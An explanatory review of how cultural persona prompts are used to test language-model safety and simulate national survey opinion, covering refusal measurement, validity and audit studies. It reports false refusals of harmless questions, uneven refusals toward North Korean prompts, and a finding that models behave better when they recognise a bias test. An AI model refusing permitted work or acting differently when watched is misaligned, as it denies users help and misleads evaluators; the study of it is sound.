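# Cultural persona prompts in AI safety testing: what they can and cannot show

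## What is a cultural persona test, and what would make it valid?

A cultural persona prompt is an instruction or background text that attaches a nationality or culture to a conversation with a language model. A tester might tell the model to answer as a Moroccan, or mention that the person asking is Moroccan, and then compare the replies with those the model gives to the same questions when the label is missing or names another country. Researchers have used such comparisons to study values, emotions and stereotypes. Safety testers usually measure whether the refusal rate, the share of requests the model turns down, rises or falls when a culture is added to the prompt. The method is easy to run, but its results are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on whom the label describes and what the tester wants to conclude.

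### Instructions and refusals

A chat model takes as input a list of messages from several parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, distinguishes between system messages, which come from OpenAI; developer messages, which come from a firm building an application on the model; and user messages, which come from the person typing. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over the developer's, and the developer's take priority over the user's. Some rules, which the document calls root-level, can't be overridden by any message. Many others are defaults, and a little context is enough to change the weakest of them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice sets aside the guideline against swearing.

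Most people see only their own part of a model's input. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what to cook and gets a healthy recipe because the model had a standing instruction (the system prompt) to provide healthy ones. Several firms can add to the system prompt without seeing one another's additions. Products also carry facts over from earlier conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of whether ChatGPT answers people differently according to their names, reported that ChatGPT at the time had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats. A nationality could reach the model the same way, in a conversation where the user never mentions it.

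A refusal is a response that declines a request, typically with some version of "I can't assist with that". Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model should refuse only particular categories of harmful instruction and otherwise comply. A refusal of a harmless request is a false refusal. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for American SAT scores broken down by ethnicity and parental education. The model should look up and report the figures rather than apologise and decline, which would violate the spec.

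Some replies are hard to class as refusals or answers because they open with a reminder that the speaker is only an AI and then answer anyway. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found such openings in 28 of 160 answers to prompts about Americans and in 8 of 137 about North Koreans, while outright refusals were mostly to the North Korean prompts. Counting both as refusals would obscure these opposite patterns, so Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for replies that hedge and then answer.

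### Why test across cultures, and why with personas

Developers offer the same models in most of the world but train and test them largely in English. Safety invariance is the requirement that a model's protection against serious harm stay the same whatever the user's culture. OpenAI commits to something close to this for its own consumer products, where localisation may not override any principle above the weakest level, except to comply with the law. Replies can still differ between users. An American hotline number would be of little use to a suicidal user in Rabat, for example, and OpenAI asks the model to give crisis contacts suited to the user's location.

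Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, notes that safety training can degrade outside English, most of all in languages with little training text and in prompts that mix languages. It cites a joint exercise in which Singapore and eight partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the purpose of such joint work as building a shared way to test whether models follow safety rules in different languages. But translating a prompt changes its language and no other part of the culture, so nothing in a translated test set would identify a user who writes in English as Kenyan.

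The direct remedy is to recruit people from the cultures being tested. In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries for red teaming, an exercise in which people try to make a model misbehave. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted cases, though IMDA warns that this partly reflects which languages the testers knew best. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue for more of these exercises, saying that residents of a country bring "authentic grounding" in its norms. IMDA told its testers to write as benign users, so they were still playing a role, but they did not have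 to fake their knowledge of Thai or Indonesian prejudice.

Human testing is slow to scale. IMDA says it is exploring automation because human testing is "very resource-intensive". An online round in December 2024 added 308 participants and 3,104 flagged responses. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round in which over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested for a different risk, data leakage. By contrast, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts through three models, varying signs of the user's race and gender.

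Researchers have reasons besides cost to use persona prompts in place of human participants. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, criticize the practice but concede that there is a case for it in pilot studies, research that would otherwise be unaffordable, and work that would expose participants to distressing material. Much safety testing would expose participants to such material. Researchers can also prompt a model to answer as a member of a group they cannot readily recruit, such as North Koreans.

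### Four places for a nationality

The label can describe four different parties, and the sample prompts below show how little the wording needs to change.

| Whom the nationality describes | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's role | "You are Moroccan. How important is religion in your life?" |
| The user | "The user is Moroccan. Answer the user's question: can I drink wine while taking ibuprofen?" |
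| A judge | "Rate how offensive this post is, from 1 to 5, as a Moroccan reader would." |
| A third person | "A Moroccan has asked to rent my spare room. Should I say yes?" |

A role-play persona tells the model to speak as someone else. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) told 26 models to imagine being a national of one of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, then asked them survey questions, many from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values. A user persona keeps the model in its usual role as assistant and changes only whom it is helping. Neumann and colleagues illustrate the difference with "You are a concerned mother" and "The user is a concerned mother", and say that the second form has been studied much less.

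A persona judge also plays a role, but its ratings replace a human rater's. Wang and colleagues list this use among the reasons for putting identities into prompts, and give the labelling of toxic posts as an example. In the last case, the nationality belongs to a third person, and neither the model nor the user has a stated culture. For example, Kashif and colleagues asked models about renting a room to, working with, or leaving children with an American or a North Korean who had a history of mental illness or current symptoms.

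Studies often mix these up, or at least cite one as if it bore on another. Results about North Korea are easy to confuse in this way. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) told models to name a single emotion as a person of a given nationality would, and one of them, Llama 3.2, refused markedly more often for countries such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia. Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Neither experiment involved a North Korean user, even though the two results look like a replication. Kashif and colleagues also cite, as independent support for their finding, uneven refusals by Llama 3.1 on survey items with a persona and on harmless prompts that mention particular groups. This evidence supports the claim that the model refuses unevenly, but we can learn little from it about which users would be refused.

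Some designs fit more than one row of the table. Besides using "imagine you are" prompts, Zahraei and colleagues asked models how an average person of the nationality would respond. This question is in the third person, but like role-play, it aims to obtain the answer such a person would give. Even so, the change in wording led the models to give some answers they had withheld in role. Position within the prompt can matter too. Neumann and colleagues found that six commercial models described social groups differently when they moved the same fact about the audience from the user's message to the system prompt.

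### Reliability and validity

Suppose a tester sends a model 500 harmless questions about medicines, once on their own and once with a note that the user is Moroccan, and the refusal rate rises from 4% to 9%. Psychologists and social scientists have terms for describing what such a result can show.

Reliability comes first. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use together with AI, defines it as whether an evaluation gives consistent results, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of models as judges, stresses the stability of scores over repeated measurement. In the Moroccan example the tester would run the questions again, and would write "The user comes from Morocco" instead of "The user is Moroccan". Chatbots answer partly at random, so a single pair of replies shows almost nothing. Eloundou and colleagues work through a case. If a model suggests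 an education project or an engineering project with equal probability to everyone, then a quarter of random pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, which looks like a stereotype, and another quarter will show the reverse. Their measure therefore subtracts the reverse rate from the forward rate, and here it comes to zero. The corresponding quantity for refusals is the average over prompts x of

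P(refusal | x, label) − P(refusal | x, no label),

with each probability estimated from repeated runs.

A test can give reliable results and still measure the wrong thing, as *SPHERE* also points out. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its authors say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of benchmarks for language models, traces the idea to psychological tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In the Moroccan example, the unobservable thing is the model's disposition to treat Moroccan users differently. A rise in refusals could come from that disposition or from a habit of caution whenever a prompt mentions anybody's nationality.

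"Safety" needs the same scrutiny. Zahraei and colleagues count a refusal when the model declines to pick a point on a survey scale, and their sensitive questions concern matters such as gender equality and religious tolerance. In *From Anger to Joy* the model declined to name an emotion. These are probably false refusals, but they make no one safer, and a study built on them has not measured protection against serious harm. The tasks in a test should cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon, which *Measuring what Matters* calls content validity.

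Convergent validity is agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains it with mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should rise and fall together if they all measure mathematical reasoning. The simplest formal version is the latent factor model, in which each score is

x_j = λ_j f + e_j.

Here f is the hidden quantity that all the measures share, λ_j is its weight in measure j, and e_j is what is peculiar to that measure. If one measure is an explicit Moroccan label and another is a Moroccan first name, a high correlation between the two patterns of refusals would suggest a common f. A low correlation would suggest that the patterns mostly reflect e_j, the peculiarities of labels and of names. The scores should also differ from those for different constructs, which psychologists call discriminant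 validity. For example, the Moroccan label should affect refusals differently from a note that the user is left-handed.

Eloundou and colleagues found encouraging agreement between two ways of giving ChatGPT a user's name, either through its memory or through a profile that users can write about themselves. The rates of harmful gender stereotypes under the two methods correlated at 0.97. But both methods used the same cue, a first name. Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues and found much weaker agreement, and the way they signalled race changed the answers more than which race they signalled.

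External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, for real users. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) argues that an instrument with good validity in one context needs fresh scrutiny in the next. Most persona tests reach the model through the programming interface that developers use, while a Moroccan with a phone uses a product built around the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's product includes custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model.

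### Simulator or stimulus

How much of this a persona must satisfy depends on what it is used for. A persona used as a simulator stands in for people. The tester wants to know what Moroccans think, or what they would find offensive, and asks the model because surveying Moroccans is expensive. The persona then has to resemble the population in its spread of opinion as well as its average, and a large empirical literature examines whether national personas do. A persona used as a stimulus stands in for a piece of information. The tester wants to know how the model responds when it learns that somebody is Moroccan, so the persona only has to be a cue that the model could encounter in use. Tonneau and colleagues describe two research traditions that roughly match these uses: work on simulation and personalisation, and audits for bias.

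Audits for bias took their design from labour economics. In an experiment that Eloundou and colleagues retell, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs and varied the names. Applicants called Emily or Greg received callbacks at a rate 50% higher than applicants called Lakisha or Jamal. The invented Lakisha did not have to be a good likeness of black American women, because the experiment gave her no opinions that could be wrong. It needed only a name that employers do see on real CVs.

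The design can be used on language models with few changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had models evaluate 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively black name and the other had a distinctively white name. The *Model Spec* applies the same idea to grading, where a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same score whether the student is Mike or Maria.

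A user persona fits the audit pattern well if the cue is realistic. Tonneau and colleagues put names in a line that imitates ChatGPT's memory, where a name could appear in real use. A bare statement that the user is Moroccan is less common in ordinary chats, but a developer serving a Moroccan market might well put one in a system prompt, and the test would cover that case.

Role-play is an awkward stimulus because the person asking a model to play a Moroccan may not be Moroccan. People do ask chatbots to play parts, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) drew its test cases from such requests in real user logs, so a role-play test can show how a model responds to them. When the persona is used as a simulator, it is hard to tell whether a refusal means that the model declined to play the part or that it played a person who would rather not answer. Even a perfect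 simulation of Moroccan opinion would not help test safety invariance, because it would not show how the model treats Moroccans.

The analogy with CVs has limits. Names suggest social class as well as race, a problem economists know from their own audits. The format of the audit can also obscure the effect of the name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested identical applications for jobs, loans and medical triage under names that signal different races and genders. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and whether applicants were rated singly or ranked together had effects that rivalled those of the names.

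An audit works only while its subject takes it for a real case. Employers in 2004 had no particular reason to suspect the CVs, but a model may recognise a test for bias and behave better in it. Consistent with this, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports that disparities in decisions about charitable aid grew several times larger when the test was disguised.

### From a changed refusal rate to a claim about real users

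*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares models with the World Values Survey, treats validity as an argument that accumulates evidence rather than a checklist. For a cultural persona test, the argument has to get from "refusals changed under the label" to "real users from that country are treated differently". That takes several steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. *More replies counted as refusals, so the model refused more often.* This assumes that the counting method catches refusals equally well under both labels. In one of the datasets of Kashif and colleagues, the original search pattern recognised "can't" only with a straight apostrophe. Twenty refusals of North Korean prompts had a curly one, and missing them would have cut the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

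2. *The model refused more often in this run, so it generally does.* The assumption is reliability: the difference is larger than chance produces, and it survives another wording of the label and another set of questions.

3. *It refuses more often because of the nationality.* This assumes that nothing else came in with the cue. An instruction to play any part at all changes a model's behaviour: *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* found richer expert content under personas, at the cost of weaker obedience to strict instructions. Dialect brings its own baggage. One of the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, OLMo 2, never inferred that a user was black from African American dialect, yet the dialect shifted its answers more than it shifted those of any other model. A useful control is a second label of the same form, with another country or with no cultural content.

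4. *It refuses more often because it takes its user to be Moroccan.* The assumption is that the label describes the user. A user persona meets it. With a role-play persona, a judge or a third person the argument stops here, however large the effect.

5. *It would react in the same way to a real Moroccan.* This assumes that real users give off cues, and that those cues act on the model as the label does. For race in the United States the gap is wide. GPT-5.2 identified black users in 99.3% of prompts that stated the fact, in 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a typical name, depending on the list of names, and in under 2% of those with only an earlier conversation to go on. Tonneau and colleagues did not test nationality, which may be easier to infer from a city or a currency, or harder.

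6. *The product therefore refuses real Moroccans more often.* This assumes that the product behaves like the model in the test, and that Moroccans send it similar requests. They may write in Arabic or French, about other medicines and other laws. Swapping a label on a fixed English question cannot register any of that, and it cannot follow a conversation very far either, because a different first reply may lead the user to write a different second message.

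Even if every step in the chain holds, different treatment is not necessarily worse treatment. Giving a Moroccan user the number of a crisis line in Rabat, for example, is different but helpful. Refusing to answer a Moroccan user's harmless question about medicines is easier to judge, because it is hard to think of a good reason to withhold what the model tells everyone else.

Testers can make fewer assumptions by putting more of the real situation into the experiment. Eloundou and colleagues started from 1.1 million English prompts written by ChatGPT subscribers, so they did not have to assume that the requests were realistic. They still supplied the names themselves, and they state that they could not determine how the differences in replies affected anyone.

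## Do national personas answer as people in those countries do?

Researchers can check how closely a persona's opinions match those of the real population (its fidelity) by comparing its answers with the World Values Survey and similar surveys. Naming a country usually moves a model's answers towards that country's average, and on many questions the simulated countries fall in roughly the right order. But the simulated averages are often far from the real ones, and the answers poorly predict what any particular person would say.

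### The early case for simulation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the first extensive case that a language model could stand in for survey respondents. They argued that GPT-3, a 2020 model, has many biases rather than one, so a suitable opening passage can bring out the attitudes of different social groups. They defined "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. Such a model should meet four criteria: readers cannot tell its answers from human ones, readers can infer from an answer the background the model was given, the answers follow naturally from that background in form and tone, and the answers reproduce the statistical patterns found in human data.

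The people whose writing fills the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds from real respondents to a large American election survey and left only the vote to the model. With V for the vote and B for the background, the estimate is

P(V) = Σ_B P_model(V | B) × P_survey(B).

The method, called silicon sampling, turned each background into a short first-person paragraph on race, sex, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and other traits. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020.

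These figures are less impressive than they look, because the paragraph usually made the vote easy to guess. Guessing that a strong Republican voted for the Republican takes little knowledge of America. For independents with no party leaning, the correlation was 0.31 in 2012, 0.41 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. They also limited their claims to groups of Americans and American politics, and did not expect the model to simulate specific individuals.

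In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic gave one of the company's models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. With no country in the prompt, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers then asked the model how someone from each of six countries would respond, and its answers shifted to resemble those of people in the country named. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect.

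A model's answers can resemble Russia's more than any other country's and still be far from what Russians say. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians called it unacceptable, and about 42% called it acceptable. The model chose "unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as someone from Russia, so it went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. It justified the choice by citing traditional family values and Orthodox morality. With the Russian prompt, it gave "acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%.

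Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested personas for 107 countries and territories. They gave five OpenAI models ten survey questions that political scientists combine to place each country on a two-dimensional map of values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The models answered first as "an average human being" and then as an average human being born and living in each country or territory, which the paper calls cultural prompting. The researchers averaged over ten wordings and measured how far each simulated country was from the real one on the map.

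With GPT-4o, the newest of the five models, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The prompt brought the answers closer to the real ones for 76 of the 107 countries (71.0%). The share was 81.3% for GPT-4-turbo and 77.6% for GPT-4. For the remaining 19% to 29% of countries, depending on the model, the prompt left the match no better or made it worse.

Persona prompts brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of people in some countries and moved them further away in others. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48. The model's default answers were already close to Finnish ones, so an accurate simulation of a Finn would have barely changed them. Distance also grew in some cases where the default answers were not close, as with Taiwan, which went from 2.40 to 3.94.

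### What the name of a country contributes

OpenAI and other developers have since replaced all of these models, and more recent work has tried to find out which part of a persona affects a model's answers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used the European Social Survey, which puts the same questions to random samples of people across Europe. (This is Chuyao Wang, who had no part in the 2024 critique of replacing human participants.) The study used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to simulate 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries on 42 questions about trust, immigration, happiness, religion, gay rights and other matters.

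For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers and the real answers separately for each of the 30 countries, then correlated the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated averages rose and fell exactly in step with the real ones. The table gives Qwen's median correlation over the 42 questions and, for comparison, the medians for two predictions that use no language model.

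| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Persona with sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same persona with the country's name | 0.52 |
| Persona with the country's name only | 0.52 |
| Persona with 20 facts, including the country | 0.44 |
| Average of the country's neighbours | 0.55 |
| Region and national income per head | 0.62 |

Nearly all of the persona's benefit comes from the country's name. Adding a respondent's education, occupation and income, which a survey researcher would want to know, lowered the correlation. Wang concludes that the label works as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation attached to the name that details about the respondent do not refine.

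To check that the models responded to the particular country name, Wang gave every respondent the wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On questions whose scales run in the usual direction, the correlation with the respondents' real countries fell to 0.34, below the 0.40 for profiles with no country name. But the answers did not match the falsely named countries much better. The other details in the profile apparently still indicated the real country.

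The answer scale caused some of the simulated country rankings to be reversed. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82, so the simulated ranking was close to the reverse of the real one. Wang had given the model only the numbers 1 to 5, without explaining that a low number meant agreement on that question. Ten of the 11 questions with reversed rankings had scales of this kind. When Wang described the two ends of the scale in words, the country's name improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 such questions in the main comparison. The original score therefore depended on how the model interpreted the scale as well as on how it represented the countries.

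Although the ranking was right, the levels were inaccurate. Qwen's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Its typical error was 18% of the length of the scale, against 5.6% for the plain average of neighbouring countries, which did better on 41 of the 42 questions. This comparison matters more than the rise from −0.03 to 0.52, because a researcher with survey data from Austria and Germany can estimate Swiss opinion better without the persona. The persona would be most useful where nobody has surveyed comparable countries, but that is also where a researcher is least able to check it.

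These results do not settle whether naming a country brings out knowledge or stereotype, since, as Wang notes, both would produce the same correlations. Wang cites Terracciano and colleagues (2005), who found that people agree about national characters that do not match the populations' measured personalities. The model did best on trust in institutions, with correlations near 0.80 for the police, parliament and the courts, and badly on how safe people feel walking alone after dark. Wang suggests tentatively, and only after seeing the results, that the model reproduces what is publicly said about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves.

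Wang tested small models, in English, on European countries, so larger models might do better. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used GPT 5.4, a much larger and newer model, to compare a quick and a slow way of generating simulated respondents, and found that both sets of answers still diverged meaningfully from those of real people.

### Groups within a country, and opinions about other countries

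A national average can hide large differences between a country's inhabitants. Tan, Liu and colleagues examined this in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), using World Values Survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore. They divided the respondents into 98 overlapping subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and took each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions as the target. The prompts described, for example, a typical Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist. On 48 of these subgroups, GPT-4.1 gave the most common answer 57.4% of the time, and seven smaller open models averaged 45.0%.

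All the subgroups shared the same most common answer on 49 of the questions, which makes the test easier. The scoring is strict, though, because answering 6 instead of 7 on a ten-point scale counts as a miss. GPT-4.1's answers were off by 18% of the scale on average. The smaller models were also more accurate for some Singaporeans than others, scoring 48.9% for Chinese people aged 16 to 24 and 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44.

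Tan and colleagues then trained the open models on the most common answers of the other 50 subgroups. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points, and one model, Sailor2-8B, went from 35.6% to 72.0%, well above GPT-4.1. They take this as a sign that the models learned to build a persona from its parts. But the training and the test used the same 214 questions, so a model could also have improved considerably by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each one. Either way, the improvement came from training the models on Singapore's survey results.

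In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) studied opinions of other countries. They assigned 193 nationalities in turn to each of four models and compared some of the answers with Pew and Gallup polls. The comparison covers only ten nationalities' views of the United States and Americans' views of ten countries.

In the polls, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States ranged from 44% in Hungary to 93% in Poland. Averaged over the four models, nine of the ten personas gave a favourable answer about 99% of the time or more, and the French persona did so 85.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the personas' answers and the polls ranged from −0.05 to 0.68, depending on the model.

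The American persona had higher rank correlations, 0.80 to 0.87, but its answers still differed from the polls by an average of 18 points. It was favourable to a given country almost always or almost never. For example, it was always favourable to Mexico, which 59% of Americans view favourably, and never to North Korea, which 9% view favourably. A model can get a high rank correlation on such a list just by sorting countries into friends and enemies. A later version of the study, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), added a fifth model and again found that answers correlated with the surveys but did not closely match their values.

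A less direct measure gave different results for the same personas. Kamruzzaman and Kim asked which nation came to mind for each of 516 adjectives or phrases, such as "peaceful" or "brutal and sluggish", and counted how often each country was named for a positive one. When the Canadian persona named the United States, the adjective was positive 31.9% of the time. Asked directly, the same persona was favourable 99.9% of the time. The figure for the Canadian public, 57%, lies between the two. A tester who used only one method would have concluded that simulated Canadians either dislike Americans or almost always view them favourably.

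Refusals distort such simulated polls further. GPT-4o declined 6.56% of the adjective questions, almost always when the adjective was negative. In the Singapore study, some models refused up to 6.66% of the questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. Dropping the refusals and averaging the remaining answers will underrepresent the opinions that safety training discourages.

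### Averages and individuals

Matching a country's average answer is weak evidence that a model simulates individuals accurately, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. For example, if a model gave every simulated Moroccan the average Moroccan answer, it would match the national mean perfectly but contain no information about how Moroccans differ from one another.

Wang's results come close to this imaginary case. Within countries, the median correlation between a simulated respondent and the real person behind the profile was at most 0.028, practically zero. An ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the model had usable information. Asking the model to predict the person's answer instead of speaking as the person made no detectable difference for Qwen. The countries with the most accurate simulated averages also weren't those with the most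 accurate simulated individuals. Averages were clearly more accurate for Switzerland than for Israel, but individuals were more accurate for Israel.

Larger models and fuller profiles do better, but the improvement is limited. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) matched 14,000 simulated respondents in 28 countries one to one with people from the same European survey. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with profiles that included the respondents' personal values as well as their circumstances. The correlation between the simulated answers and the matched person's answers was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

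A little algebra shows why the figures are no higher. Write a real person's answer as

y = f(x) + e,

where x is the profile, f(x) is the average answer of people with that profile, and e is whatever sets this person apart from them. In the human data, the profile explained 19.2% of the variation in answers, so the correlation between y and f(x) is √0.192, or about 0.44. No simulator that has only the profile can be expected to do better than that. If ŷ is the simulated answer, and the model knows nothing about e, then

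corr(ŷ, y) = corr(ŷ, f(x)) × corr(f(x), y).

Suchecki and Florès put the correlation between the simulated answer and f(x), the typical answer for a profile, at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. The correlation for real people is 0.44, so the models were closer to the typical answer than real people with that profile are. But the models missed nearly everything that makes a person untypical. If they had captured only the typical answer, their correlations with real people's answers would be 0.59 and 0.55 multiplied by 0.44, or 0.26 and 0.24, which is close to the observed 0.28 and 0.26.

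Running the same persona many times does not bring those differences back. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated runs varied only 12% as much as real people with the same profile do. So when Kamruzzaman and Kim ran each national persona 100 times, the results for Hungary, for example, were closer to one stereotyped Hungarian answering 100 times than to a poll of 100 Hungarians. This rules out using a national persona to represent a particular user.

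The obvious remedy is to tell the model more about the person, but results are mixed. Park and colleagues (2024), whom Wang cites, built simulated people from interviews or survey answers. The simulations matched the real people's responses 82% to 86% as well as those people matched their own responses two weeks later. Peng and colleagues (2026) ran 19 studies with "digital twins" based on detailed data about individuals, and according to Suchecki and Florès, the correlations with the real people averaged only about 0.2. Both approaches also give the model far more information than the one-line national label that safety testers use.

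### Personas built from measured values

The best case for improvement at the country level comes from Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They argue that nationality and age are only indirect signs of what somebody values, so they put the values themselves into the prompt. They simulate Moldova as follows.

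1. Draw real Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and take their answers to the ten questions behind the map that Tao and colleagues used.
2. Turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", so that ten sentences make up one persona. A language model writes the sentences in advance, one for every possible answer.
3. Give the model a persona and a new survey question, and record the probability it assigns to each option.
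4. Average these probabilities over all the personas to get a predicted distribution for Moldova.
5. Widen the distribution, because the model's answers are less varied than human ones.

The sentences describing a persona need careful wording. A model told to describe a person who opposes homosexuality tends to describe a general conservative, with stereotypical views on taxes and the army too. Abels and colleagues told the model writing the personas to avoid such inferences, and personas written without this instruction predicted real answers less accurately.

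The last step requires some mathematics. The usual way to make a model's answers more varied is to raise the "temperature" T, which replaces each option's probability p_k with a quantity proportional to p_k^(1/T). This flattens the distribution but also drags its average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k).

Here r_k is the number of the option on the scale, and they choose β to keep the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives the four options on a scale probabilities of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%, for an average of 2.98. Setting T to 2 changes them to about 6%, 19%, 56% and 19%, and the average drops to 2.88. The correction then shifts some probability toward the higher options, giving about 4%, 16%, 57% and 23%, which restores the average to 2.98. The share of the population assigned to the third option has fallen from 81% to about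 57%.

Abels and colleagues tried this on 35 other survey questions in ten countries, nine of which they chose because they lie at the outer edges of the map. The 12 models came from recent families, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas produced smaller errors than a bare country label, a demographic persona or a prompt to answer as a typical human. The paper reports the gains for each model and country but gives no single overall figure. The largest gains were for countries that training data represents poorly, such as Ghana, and considerably narrowed those countries' gap with the United Kingdom. Adding nationality to a persona that already contained values made only a modest difference. After the widening step, the spread of answers was also much closer to the spread of human answers.

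This success has two limits. Some of the 35 questions, such as how important religion is or whether divorce can be justified, are close to the values the personas already state. And the comparison was with other ways of prompting rather than with a statistical prediction from the same survey answers, the kind of method that outperformed the persona in Wang's study.

The method also needs a lot of human data: individual answers to the ten value questions from the population being simulated, and real answers to other questions to learn how much to widen the distributions. Testers can get both for the many countries in the World Values Survey, and they don't need many personas, since most of the gain came with the first few. But personas were appealing partly because they might represent people researchers cannot reach. The method can't do this for North Koreans, for example, because testers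 have neither kind of data for them.

### From opinions to risky requests

Safety testers mostly want to know what people will ask a model to do and whether it will respond properly, which surveys don't measure. For example, one of the 35 questions in the study by Abels and colleagues is whether suicide can ever be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. A persona might match the Ghanaian average exactly, and a tester would still not know how a suicidal Ghanaian would word a message to a chatbot, in which language, after what earlier messages, or whether they would use the word "suicide" at all. Survey answers don't show this because the researcher supplies the question and the possible answers, while someone making a request has to come up with the whole message.

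The Singapore data show a gap between choosing an option and writing freely. Training raised the open models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 17.4 points. Tan and colleagues then had the trained models answer in their own words, and a judging model compared the replies with GPT-4.1's. The models' win rate on expressed values rose by only 2.2 points on average, and several of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance. These prompts still asked for opinions, and requests for help with something dangerous differ even more from multiple-choice questions.

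People's survey answers predict some of their behavior. Tao and colleagues note this for the World Values Survey, but warn that the same can't be assumed of a model's answers. A Jordanian woman's strong religious belief affects what she reads, buys and asks, as well as how she answers the survey. A model may give the same answer, but whatever produced that answer need not also produce the requests she would make. Durmus and colleagues similarly caution that the surveys they used have limited construct validity when a model takes them, because they were not designed for language models.

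Safety also depends heavily on unusual people. If one user in 10,000 asks for help with making a poison, a simulation could reproduce the other 9,999 perfectly and still be useless for testing how the model handles that request. National personas are weakest here because they tend to give the typical answer for a profile, and the typical person in Morocco or Finland does not want to poison anyone. A tester can instruct the persona to make a dangerous request, but then the danger comes from the instruction, and the survey evidence gives no reason to think the persona would word the request as a real Moroccan poisoner would.

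Researchers have tested whether personas' opinions match those of real people from the same country. In principle, they could test requests the same way, by comparing simulated messages with real ones. They would need a representative record of what people in different countries ask chatbots, including requests people would want to keep private. Public surveys of values go back decades, but they don't include this data.

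## Are the simulated people stereotypes?

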